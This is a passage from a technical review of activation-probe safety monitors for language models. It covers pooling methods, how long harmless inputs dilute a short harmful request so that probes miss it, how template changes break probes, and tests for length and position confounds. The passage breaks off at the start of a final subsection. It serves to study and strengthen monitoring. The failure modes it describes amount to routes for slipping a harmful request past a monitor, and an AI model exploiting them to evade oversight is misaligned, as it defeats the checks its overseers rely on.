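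Despite these advantages, the score still isn't independent of length. The last token's position equals the prompt's length, and attention has to bring information from every earlier part of the prompt into one vector. That vector may represent a request more weakly when the request is far from the end, which is one possible interpretation of Doda's results. Averaging over the user's text preserves information about the request more directly, but added text dilutes it.

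Last-token reading is also less suited to following a model while it writes, because the last token keeps changing. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probes for harmfulness and other properties over a model's reasoning, and reports that the max-pooled and mean-pooled scores were stable but the last-token score was not. A monitor that makes one decision before the response starts doesn't have this problem.

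### The dependence on the chat template

In a chat model, the last token before the response is usually part of the template, such as a newline after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Every prompt then ends in the same token, so a difference in final punctuation, like the one between AdvBench and Alpaca, cannot affect the score through the identity of the token being read. A shared last token reduces this confounder but does not remove it, because the last token can still attend to the punctuation before it.

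The template's tokens also seem to be a good place to look for a safety signal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, in several families of chat models, the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn separate harmful from harmless cases far better than the tokens of the response do. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a signal for whether the model would refuse was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. This is likely because chat training teaches the model to determine at this point how it will respond.

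The same concentration makes the monitor fragile. If developers train a probe on the newline after the assistant marker, but the deployed software leaves that marker out, the probe reads the user's final word or full stop instead. Both classes have different average activations there than at the newline, so the probe's threshold and direction may no longer fit. A new template, or text that an application adds after the user's message, could cause a similar problem. The finding on tags by Bricken and colleagues supports this concern, but none of these studies measured how much a last-token harm probe's performance drops when only the template changes.

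A probe at this position may also learn to predict refusal instead of recognizing harm. In training data made up of direct requests, the model usually refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest, so the two labels nearly coincide. They differ when the model is about to comply with a harmful request, which is when a monitor is most needed. A probe that had learned to predict refusal would miss that request. This could explain some of Doda's misses, and comparing the missed requests with those the model answered would help test it.

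A probe at the last token can still distinguish a harmful request from an unsafe response. In an example from Li and colleagues where Llama refused a harmful request, a probe for harmful requests gave 0.998 and a probe for unsafe responses gave 0.069 at the same token. Developers who want to detect harmful requests should therefore train on both examples the model answers and examples it refuses, using the same template as in deployment. If they pool over the prompt instead, they should leave out the template's opening tokens and train the probe on the same tokens it will read in deployment.

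## Gemini's production probes and inputs of different lengths

Inputs in deployment can also differ in length from those a probe was trained on. A developer might train a probe on short prompts and then run it on a million tokens of code. Kramár and colleagues found that this shift caused errors in the probes they built for Gemini. Probes that averaged over the whole input missed most harmful requests in long inputs, while several that took a maximum flagged many harmless inputs.

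### The task and the test inputs

The cyberattack probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only for the user's input. The training set had 3,175 prompts, including 1,928 short attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens, and no long inputs.

The harmless long inputs in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make them, Kramár and colleagues took users' coding requests, had Gemini recall several related code repositories, and put this code before or after each request. They built the long attacks in a similar way, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, so each long attack is a short harmful passage in a very large amount of code.

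### How pooling treats a short harmful passage

Let sⱼ be the score of token j and aⱼ its attention value. For an input of n tokens, mean pooling gives Σ sⱼ / n, and attention pooling gives

Σ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

The maximum of rolling means applies the attention formula within every window of w tokens and takes the largest result.

Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens. Their attention and rolling-mean probes pass each activation through a small neural network, then add up the results of several heads, each with its own scores and attention values. Kramár and colleagues also introduce MultiMax, which takes the highest token score for each head.

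Suppose that a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 4 per token, that all other tokens score −2, and that the monitor raises a flag above 0. Suppose also that each harmful token has an attention value 5 higher than the others, which gives it 148 times their weight. One head would then produce these scores:

| Pooling | Input of 200 tokens | Input of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.999 |
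| Attention | 3.96 | −1.90 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| MultiMax | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Mean pooling dilutes the passage's contribution in proportion to the length of the input. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this dilution for pairs of contrasting true-or-false claims. The difference between a pair's mean-pooled activations was almost exactly the difference between their last-token activations, divided by the number of tokens.

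Attention only partly prevents dilution. In the longer input, the 100 harmful tokens get 1.6% of the total weight. To get half, they would need attention values 9.1 higher than those of the other 899,900 tokens, because ln(899,900/100) ≈ 9.1. Training on short prompts is unlikely to produce such a large gap, because a much smaller one already separates the examples.

A rolling mean is unaffected by the rest of the input as long as one window falls inside the harmful passage. It is also supposed to suppress isolated spikes, but attention weights can prevent this. In a ten-token window where one token scores 4 and the other nine score −2, the mean is −1.4 if all ten have the same attention value. If the high-scoring token's attention value is 5 higher than the others', the mean is 3.7, almost as high as the spike itself. The same could happen with an outlier at the first token of the input.

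### Errors on short and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
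| Trained with attention, read with MultiMax | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Trained with rolling means, read with MultiMax | 8.12% | 1.73% | 0.5% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

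In the paper's table, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs and missed most of the long attacks, which is what dilution would produce. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that attention pooling raises too many false alarms on long inputs.

The test error is a weighted average over nine test sets, and false alarms on ordinary traffic count the most. The paper's formula gives them a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, but the published averages match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With that weight, false alarms on ordinary traffic make up 88% of the total weight, so an attention probe that misses most long attacks can still have a test error of only 3.53%.

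Training on long inputs gave the lowest test error of any probe, 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much. For a million-token prompt, the activations from one layer take up about 8 gigabytes, at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number. The full set of activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the training software had to keep moving data in and out.

Kramár and colleagues compare this result with 2.53% for a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. That design was trained only on short inputs, but the search that produced it used errors on some long inputs as feedback. The two rolling-mean probes, at 2.50% and 2.64%, are therefore better evidence that a probe can handle long inputs without training on them. Kramár and colleagues chose the 2.64% probe for further experiments because the other's results were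 more uncertain.

These differences are too small to rank the best designs. In resampling tests, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time. The ranking also depends on how errors are weighted. With the stated weight of 5 for missed attacks, the rolling-mean probe read with MultiMax would have an error of about 3.6%, compared with 3.9% for the probe trained on long inputs.

### How length alone raises a maximum

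A monitor that takes a maximum raises a false alarm if any harmless token crosses its threshold. If each token does so with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−pn)

Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 for every token, regardless of the input's length. An input of 1,000 tokens then has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance. At 900,000 tokens, a false alarm is almost certain.

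The maximum score grows slowly with input length. If token scores follow a normal distribution, their expected maximum is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 tokens and 4.4 for 100,000. To bring the false-alarm rate at 100,000 tokens back to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations. If harmful passages score only slightly above the old threshold, even this small increase can make the monitor miss many of them.

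When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight in choosing probes and thresholds, the probe trained with attention and read with MultiMax flagged 3.82% of harmless long inputs instead of 43.97%. But it missed 24.13% of short attacks instead of 8.35%.

#### Correlation between tokens

Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, because they belong to the same sentence and their activations draw on much of the same context. False alarms therefore come in runs. If the average run has c tokens and the rate per token stays at p, there are only pn/c runs in n tokens, and

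P ≈ 1 − exp(−pn/c)

Correlation can also extend over a whole text. A long discussion of malware, for example, may produce false alarms throughout, while a cookery article produces none. The last column below assumes that all false alarms come from a tenth of texts, where the rate per token is ten times as high:

| Length in tokens | Independent tokens | Runs of ten tokens | Only a tenth of texts affected |
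|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 900,000 | 99.99% | 59% | 10% |

With runs, an input has to be ten times as long to reach the same false-alarm rate. Differences between texts limit how high that rate can go, because most texts never produce a false alarm at any length.

Alfano and colleagues, for example, built a monitor that divides each agent session into chunks, such as a request or an action. It flagged 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions and 5.44% of those sessions. Their published rates imply about 13 chunks per harmless session, so independent false alarms would have affected up to 10% of sessions. The false alarms were instead concentrated in fewer sessions, with about two flagged chunks in each affected session.

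Alfano and colleagues set their threshold by the share of whole sessions flagged, because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. This accounts for length and correlation if the calibration sessions are as long as those in deployment.

Correlation also weakens the common remedy of requiring several high scores in a row. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard-Stream, a safety classifier that reads text as a model writes it, needs two consecutive unsafe tokens to raise a flag. If tokens were independent and p = 1 in 100,000, this rule would cut the false-alarm rate at 100,000 tokens from 63% to about 0.001%. If false alarms come in runs that average ten tokens and vary in length at random, the rate falls only from 9.5% to 8.6%, because nine in ten runs last at least two tokens.

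### Dilution, extra chances and drift

Dilution makes a monitor miss attacks in long inputs, while extra chances to cross the threshold cause false alarms. Drift with position could cause missed attacks if it lowers the scores, or false alarms if it raises them.

Kramár and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence of dilution. Probes trained with attention missed 87.88% of long attacks when they also used attention for the final score, but none when they used MultiMax instead. Some tokens must therefore still have had high scores. This comparison isn't conclusive on its own, because the MultiMax version also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, so some of its detections may have come from the surrounding code. The selected rolling-mean probe's results are more convincing, since it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long inputs.

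Because of the causal mask, code that comes after a harmful request can't affect the request's activations. When the request comes first, its activations are therefore the same as if it stood alone, so neither drift nor context can explain why a probe misses it. If the three placements were equally common, the mean probe's miss rate of 99.13% means that it missed at least 97% of the requests placed first, even if it missed every request placed elsewhere. For the attention probe, the minimum is 64%. Both figures are far above the miss rates on short attacks, so dilution must cause much of the failure.

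MultiMax probes might flag more long inputs because more tokens give more chances for a high score, because scores drift upward late in the input, or because the added code resembles code used in attacks. The experiments do not separate the first two explanations. The linear mean probe flagged 0.5% of long harmless inputs and 1.05% of short ones, which is evidence against a general upward drift in its scores. But a maximum depends only on the highest scores, and those could drift without changing the average much. Comparing false-alarm rates for equally long stretches at different depths of the same input would help, since those rates would stay constant if the number of tokens were the only cause.

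Alfano and colleagues found some signs of an effect beyond pooling. Their monitor and the ones they compared it with became worse at telling harmful chunks from harmless ones as the preceding text got longer. One of the comparison monitors scores each token separately, so dilution by pooling can't explain its decline. Alfano and colleagues caution that chunks late in a session also differ in content.

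In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a more controlled test on 15 text-based safety classifiers. They placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. The classifiers' detection rate for harmful inputs fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When the researchers filled the same lengths by repeating the harmful passage, the rate fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution by harmless text, and some from length itself.

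Chen and colleagues also found that in six of these classifiers, the token used for classification attended three to five times less to the harmful passage in the longest inputs. This fits the earlier concern that the last token may only weakly represent a distant request, although they did not test probes.

### Smoothing in Anthropic's probes

Researchers at Anthropic had encountered the problem with mean pooling a year earlier, in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with bioweapons.

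Their remedy was to keep the mean-pooled training and change only how the probe reads a new prompt. A logistic function turns each token's score into a value pₜ between 0 and 1, which then enters a moving average:

mₜ = 0.5 pₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁, with m₀ = 0

The prompt's score is the highest mₜ. The moving-average probe outperformed a separate classifier that needed about 2% of the main model's computation, while the mean-pooled probe did worse than a classifier that needed 0.6%. A probe that read the last token of an added question about biological harm did about as well as the moving-average probe, but the question required extra computation.

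The moving average also limits the influence of the first token. Since pₜ can't exceed 1 and the average starts at 0, the first token can raise it to at most 0.5, and reaching a threshold of 0.9 takes at least four high-scoring tokens in a row. The same limit applies to an isolated spike later in a harmless text.

Kramár and colleagues tested a version of this method on Gemini. It missed 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of harmless long inputs. Their formula averages raw scores, which have no upper limit, so a first token with a raw score of 40 would raise the average to 20 and could trigger a false alarm by itself. This may explain some of the false alarms, but Kramár and colleagues did not compare the two versions.

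#### Sliding windows during training

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) brought smoothing into training in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their probe for Claude, Anthropic's model, averages the scores of the last 16 tokens and is trained with a loss that gives more weight to high-scoring positions. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe missed the fewest when it used both the averaging and the weighted loss. In deployment, they replaced the 16-token window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

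Their loss skips the first 15 positions, where the window is not yet full, unless the whole text is shorter than 16 tokens. The first token still affects the loss because the first full window includes it. If that token scores 40 and the others score 0, the window averages 2.5. No later window includes the first token, so its influence on training is small.

The tests on recorded attacks used at most 20,000 tokens of context, so they provide little evidence about inputs of a million tokens. False alarms from the probe matter less in the full system, because the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and the system refused only 0.05% of requests.

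#### Averaging the highest windows

He and colleagues use the same 16-token windows but train on the average of the eight highest window scores. They add a penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method caught 35.55% more harmful conversations, in relative terms, than strong earlier streaming probes.

The eight windows can overlap, so they provide less evidence than eight independent windows would. A token in the middle of a text appears in 16 consecutive windows. If it scores 40 and all other tokens score 0, the eight highest windows each average 2.5, so averaging them gives the same score as using only the highest one. If the first token has the score of 40 instead, it appears in only one full window, and the average over eight windows falls to 0.31. The method therefore suppresses an outlier at the first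 token much more than one in the middle of the text.

In deployment, He and colleagues also use a moving average, but give new values a weight of only 0.1. Performance fell steadily as they increased this weight to 0.7, which suggests their probe benefits from evidence spread over many tokens. The best setting may differ for a short harmful passage, because slow averaging mixes it with the harmless text before it.

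He and colleagues also compared their probe with Gemini's rolling-mean design. They used log-space AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. On a set of biology conversations, their probe scored 68.3% with Llama 3.1, compared with 19.6% for the Gemini design. On another set the gap was much smaller, and with Gemma 2 the Gemini design did better. The conversations about chemical and biological weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, so this comparison doesn't show which design is better for very long inputs.

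Their probe still raises false alarms in long, harmless conversations full of technical terms. Smoothing can't remove these, because the high scores continue over many tokens instead of appearing as isolated spikes.

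## How to test a monitor for dependence on position

A developer can test whether a monitor depends on position by comparing it with a classifier that uses only length or position, or by changing a prompt's length and layout while keeping the request the same. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this dependence. Researchers have published several such controls, but mostly for refusal rates, deception measures and text-based classifiers, so it is partly an inference that they also apply to activation-based monitors of harmful intent.

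### Length-only baselines

A length-only baseline is a classifier whose only input is the number of characters or tokens in a prompt. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) computed one while auditing how researchers evaluate attacks that disguise a request, for example by replacing Latin letters with similar Cyrillic ones. It used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 100 benign requests on matching themes. Harmful requests had about 86 characters and benign ones about 74, a difference of roughly two words. Length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.654.

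Encoding the requests didn't remove the difference, because longer requests stayed longer. The Cyrillic version used about four times as many tokens per character, but the increase was nearly uniform, and token counts gave almost the same AUROC as character counts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on these requests would clearly be using more than length, but if its AUROC were 0.70, length could explain most of the improvement over guessing.

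In one test by Li and colleagues, length did better than the activations. The model received a request under a changed conversational persona, and the score from its activations had to predict whether a follow-up succeeded. They compared this score with a logistic regression on the length of the model's response:

| Model | AUROC of the activation score | AUROC of response length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.995 |
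| Qwen3-8B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.665 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.548 | 0.710 |

Response length is harder to interpret than prompt length. Refusals are usually shorter than compliant answers, so response length may result from the outcome the monitor should predict. Controlling for it could remove part of the real signal.

### Shuffling labels within length groups

A common significance test shuffles the labels many times and checks whether the real AUROC is higher than the shuffled ones. This can establish that a monitor separates the classes, but not what it uses to do so. Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among examples of similar length, which works as follows:

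1. Divide the examples into groups by length.
2. Shuffle the labels within each group, keeping the number of harmful examples in each group the same.
3. Recompute the measure with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and compare the real value with the results.

Suppose a monitor gives every long prompt a score of 1 and every short prompt a score of 0, and the test set looks like this:

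| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful | 20 | 80 |

A random harmful prompt outscores a random benign one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie with probability 0.32, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.80. Ordinary shuffling gives about 0.50, so the monitor's 0.80 looks highly significant. Shuffling within the two groups gives exactly 0.80 every time, so there is no evidence that the monitor uses anything except length.

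Zhang and colleagues applied this test to refusal rates rather than probe scores. They measured the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for benign ones. For encoded requests, this gap exceeded the shuffled values by 0.13 to 0.43 in three models, and the fourth model had no gap. Matching the requests by length changed the gap by at most 0.024. So although length separated the harmful requests from the benign ones, it had little effect on which ones the models refused.

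Their first attempt at this control failed because they subtracted the length baseline's AUROC of 0.654 from a difference in refusal rates, and the two are on different scales. If a monitor's reported result is an AUROC, the shuffled values should be AUROCs too. Wide groups still contain differences in length, while very narrow ones may contain only one class, in which case shuffling changes nothing.

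### Padding prompts to the same length

In Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, the control is to lengthen the shorter prompts. *Rift* proposes a measure of deception called residual rank. It starts from a matrix with one row for each token's activation. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, measure how much of the matrix lies along successive perpendicular directions. The residual rank is

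1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Residual rank is high when the activations spread over many directions. A matrix with eight rows or fewer has at most eight non-zero singular values, so its residual rank is zero. Longer prompts can therefore have a higher residual rank whatever they are about.

The prompts that told Qwen2.5-1.5B to lie were longer than the honest ones because they contained role-play instructions. For 20 geographical facts, Nyoma added repeated "Note:" tokens to the start of the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The honest prompts' average residual rank rose from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lying prompts. The ratio of the lying prompts' average rank to the honest prompts' fell from 1.489 to 1.326, while the AUROC stayed at 1.000.

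Nyoma concludes that length doesn't explain the separation. It doesn't explain all of it for these prompts, but padding removed a third of the amount by which the ratio exceeded 1. The AUROC stayed at its maximum despite this change because the two groups still didn't overlap. A developer should therefore look at the scores themselves as well as the AUROC.

The sample is also small. The lie had the higher residual rank for all 20 facts, but a 95% confidence interval for that success rate extends down to 83%. With only 20 honest prompts, the lowest nonzero false-positive rate is 5%, so this test can't measure the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

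#### What repeated filler changes

Copies of "Note:" probably have similar activations, so repeating it as filler increases the residual rank less than the same amount of ordinary text would. The control may therefore underestimate the effect of length.

Filler at the start can also change the attention sink. In repeated-token experiments by Kiya and colleagues, massive activations appeared at the copies before the first different token and then subsided. This happened consistently in three of five models, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B it depended on the tokens. These experiments don't show that the effect occurred in *Rift*, because "Note:" may be two alternating tokens, which would weaken it. Peng and colleagues describe earlier findings that the sink disappears in Mistral and Llama models when the input consists of copies of the first token.

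Padding caused an unexplained failure in another of Nyoma's experiments, which trained a deception probe on one model and tested it on another. With padded prompts, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUC near 0 means the probe scored almost every honest prompt as more deceptive than the lying prompts, whereas a lost signal would give about 0.5. The padding also greatly increased the distance between Phi-3's representations of honest and lying prompts. Nyoma could not separate the effect of the added length from the effect of the filler text.

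The content of the filler can matter even when it is varied text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a text-based detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. An injected instruction scored an average of 0.600 when surrounded by 600 characters of neutral padding, but only 0.007 when surrounded by the same amount of coherent, harmless text, so the context caused the difference. A test of position should use several kinds of filler and check whether they give the same result.

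### Matching prompts and subtracting length

Matching compares harmful and benign prompts of similar length without adding any text, but it can discard a lot of data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) paired reasoning problems with factual questions of nearly the same token length, which left only 20 usable examples. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used a looser method on two sets of prompts with median lengths of 248 and 113 characters. It divided the prompts into 30 length ranges and took the same number from each set within each range, which left 1,076 examples per class.

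The alternative is to subtract the part of each activation that length predicts. For a prompt with activation h and n tokens, a linear regression on other prompts gives two vectors, α and β, and the adjusted activation is

h′ = h − (α + βn)

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this method on a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) removed a length direction from a probe for flawed research methods. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) made a similar adjustment to a count of hedging words such as "maybe", which seemed to predict whether a model's answer to a maths problem was correct:

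| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after subtracting length |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for correct code | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| Probe for flawed methods, tested on new domains | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Count of hedging words | 0.807 | 0.474 |

The two probes kept most of their signal, while the count of hedging words turned out to measure length. Prompt length alone predicted correct code with an AUROC of 0.657, and nonlinear classifiers using prompt length did no better.

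Subtraction keeps all the data, but it removes only a linear effect. The drift measured in Llama-3.2-3B was concentrated in the first 25 tokens, so a straight line would fit it poorly. Subtraction also removes any real evidence of harm that increases with length. Matching does not assume a linear effect, so it is the better main test when enough prompts remain after matching.

### Checking whether the model needs the direction

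A direction v that separates harmful from benign prompts may have little to do with how the model responds to harmful requests. In a necessity check, researchers remove v from the model's activations as it runs and see whether its behaviour changes. If v is necessary for refusal, the model should start answering requests it would otherwise refuse. Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction with a test of this kind. If behaviour doesn't change, the probe may be using something that merely accompanies harmful requests, such as length.

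Adding the direction provides weaker evidence, because adding a large enough vector can disrupt the model's output regardless of what the vector represents. When Nyoma added a deception direction to honest runs, all eight answers no longer contained the correct word, but they were incoherent and none contained a plausible lie.

Differences of means are especially vulnerable because they include everything that differs between the class averages. Suppose v consists of a harm component of magnitude 1 and a perpendicular prompt-length component of magnitude 2. Removing v removes only a fifth of any activation along the harm component, so the model may continue to refuse. The probe could still classify well if harmful prompts are longer.

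A simple calculation can reveal such a mixture. First subtract each class's average from its own examples, then find the direction p, with norm 1, along which the remaining activations vary most. Remove p from the difference of means:

v′ = v − (v · p)p

cos(v, v′) = √(1 − (v · p)² / ‖v‖²)

If p is the length component in this example, the cosine is √(1 − 4/5) = 0.45. A cosine near 1 would mean that v contains almost none of p. A low value is a warning because it means that much of v lies along p, which describes differences among prompts with the same label. To find out whether p represents length, the developer can correlate h · p with the number of tokens, separately for each class. The developer can then run the necessity check on v′ as well. If removing v′ changes refusals and removing v doesn't, v′ is the better candidate for the harm direction.

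A monitor that fails a necessity check can still be useful, because its probe may detect harmful content that the model represents but doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse. Passing the check doesn't prove that v is free of the length confound, since v can contain both a necessary component and a length component.

Removing a direction may also damage the model's general abilities. Li and colleagues checked for this with standard benchmarks. In Llama, removal didn't reduce accuracy on general knowledge or school maths. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on 100 maths problems fell from 25% to 22%, which is more than their limit allowed but a difference of only three problems. They also compared three methods of measuring a direction's effect on individual prompts. In all four model families, the results of one method barely correlated with those of the other two.

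### Keyword detectors pass position tests

Moving, padding and matching prompts can leave their wording unchanged, so a monitor that responds only to words such as "bomb" can pass every position test and still raise false alarms on history questions. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of linear probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. The original score therefore depended heavily on those words, although the removal did more than erase a signal, which would have left the AUROC near 0.5. *False Sense of Security* also found that probes had learned trigger words and instructional patterns.

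*The Illusion of Intent* also introduces a better test for this problem, which uses pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Paraphrasing can miss a shortcut if the paraphrases preserve it. The probes in Li and colleagues' original audit passed a paraphrase test, with AUROC changing by only 0.7 points, but the paraphrases kept the item numbers that correlated with the label.

### A procedure with an invented example

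The test prompts must come from requests that were not used in training, because a moved or padded copy of a training prompt still contains the same request. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on plain requests and tested them on encoded versions of the same requests, and the probes seemed almost perfect. On new requests, the AUROC was only 0.618 to 0.811, and Zhang and colleagues withdrew the result.

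The example below applies each step to an imaginary monitor with invented figures. The monitor is a mean-pooled linear probe on a chat model that adds a BOS token. In both the training and test data, harmful prompts have a median length of 60 tokens and benign ones 25. On 10,000 test prompts of each class, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.92 and catches 37% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR.

#### Fit baselines on length, position and norm

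The developer trains three small classifiers, one using only the number of tokens, one using only the request's starting position, and one using only the average activation norm. For a last-token monitor, the position and norm of the last token should replace the second and third inputs. These baselines show how well a monitor could perform without using the request's content.

If a baseline's AUROC is close to the monitor's, the monitor may depend on position. Li and colleagues require a probe to score at least ten points higher than a baseline that uses only the input embeddings. That margin is a convention, but it is a useful starting point for these baselines too.

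In the example, prompt length has an AUROC of 0.86 and average norm has 0.85, while starting position has 0.50 because every prompt uses the same template. The monitor's AUROC is only 0.06 higher than that of length. The norm baseline mostly reflects length, because the BOS token has a norm of 560 and other tokens have norms of about 40. The average norm is therefore 60.8 in a 25-token prompt and 48.7 in a 60-token one.

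#### Match or stratify by length

Next, the developer selects equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts in each narrow length range and recomputes the AUROC. A length baseline close to 0.50 confirms that the matching worked. A large drop in the monitor's AUROC counts as a failure, though Li and colleagues allow a difference of up to five points. The developer then shuffles labels within length groups on the full test set to check whether the monitor uses anything besides length.

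Matching leaves 3,000 prompts of each class in the example. The AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.83, and the TPR at 1% FPR falls from 37% to 16%. Shuffling within length groups gives an average AUROC of 0.78 on the full set, well below the real 0.92. The monitor therefore detects some content but also benefits from length. Some of the drop could occur because matching keeps unusually short harmful prompts, which may be harder to recognize. The next steps test this by changing the length of individual prompts.

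#### Put neutral text in front

The developer adds different amounts of harmless text, such as 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens, between the template and the request. The monitor's scores on benign prompts should stay about the same, so a steady rise or fall as the text gets longer indicates that the monitor depends on position. Bondielli and colleagues' "1." prefix would be too short to reveal this gradual drift.

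The same text should also go after the request, where the causal mask keeps it from changing the request's activations. If both placements change the score equally, pooling is the likely cause. If only text before the request changes the score, either position or context has changed the activations, and different kinds of filler can help distinguish the two.

Suppose the monitor gives the BOS token a score of −60, each token of one harmful request 3, and each benign or filler token 1. The averages are:

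| Prompt | No filler | 200 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, 25 tokens | −1.44 | 0.73 |
| Harmful, 60 tokens | 1.95 | 1.22 |

The benign text's score rises by more than two points, almost entirely because the BOS token's score of −60 is now averaged over 225 tokens instead of 25. Putting the filler after the request gives the same values, which confirms that pooling is responsible.

#### Place the same passage at several positions

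This test keeps the total length fixed and moves the request through a longer text. Chen and colleagues discarded any surrounding passage that one of their safety classifiers flagged, then placed harmful passages 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through the surrounding text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied length, the share of harmful text and its location separately, with 128 repetitions of each combination. Repeating the test with different surrounding texts matters because the effect of a single unusual neighbouring paragraph could otherwise be mistaken for a position effect.

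The developer should record both the monitor's score and the average score of the request's own tokens. The monitor fails the test if either one changes consistently with depth, whether the request is harmful or benign. In the example, the harmful request's tokens average between 2.9 and 3.0 at all five positions, so this monitor is affected by length but not by the location of the request.

#### Find sink tokens, drop them and refit

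Sinks can occur at tokens other than BOS, so the developer lists every token with a norm above a cutoff, such as ten times the median. The developer should select tokens by these measurements, not by their type. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that boundary tokens such as newlines had a median size of 0.71 in the massive-activation dimensions, compared with 0.73 for content tokens. Removing all punctuation would therefore have discarded many ordinary activations in that model.

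A second way to identify a sink is to check whether a token's activation points in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found this to be true of sinks in the middle of a sequence. Attention is a less convenient test for short prompts. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a rule that counts a token as a sink if it receives far more attention than the average token, for example 1,000 times as much. In a single head, each token gives out a total attention of 1, so the average token receives 1 and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the prompt. With a threshold of 1,000 times the average, a prompt under 1,000 tokens therefore can't contain a sink.

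Dropping the sinks only at test time shows how much they contribute to the existing monitor's score. But the monitor's direction and threshold still come from training data that included them, so a drop in performance may only reflect this mismatch. Refitting without the sinks shows how well a monitor can work without them. The refit should repeat every choice that depended on the activations, including the layer, any selected latents and the threshold. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* sets an example in its boundary-token test, which repeated the whole analysis after excluding those tokens.

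The example has two kinds of sink, the BOS token and a newline with a norm of 500 that occurs early in some prompts. Its results are:

| Version | AUROC, all prompts | AUROC, matched by length | TPR at 1% FPR, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.83 | 16% |
| Sinks dropped only at test time | 0.87 | 0.86 | 21% |
| Refitted without sinks | 0.92 | 0.91 | 33% |

Dropping the sinks at test time helps on matched prompts, but it seems harmful when measured on all prompts because it removes a length cue that happens to help on this test set. Refitting the monitor without them helps more than dropping them only at test time, since the original direction was partly fitted to the outlier instead of the request. The refitted monitor's score also falls by only one point when the developer matches prompts by length.

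#### A drop with an innocent explanation

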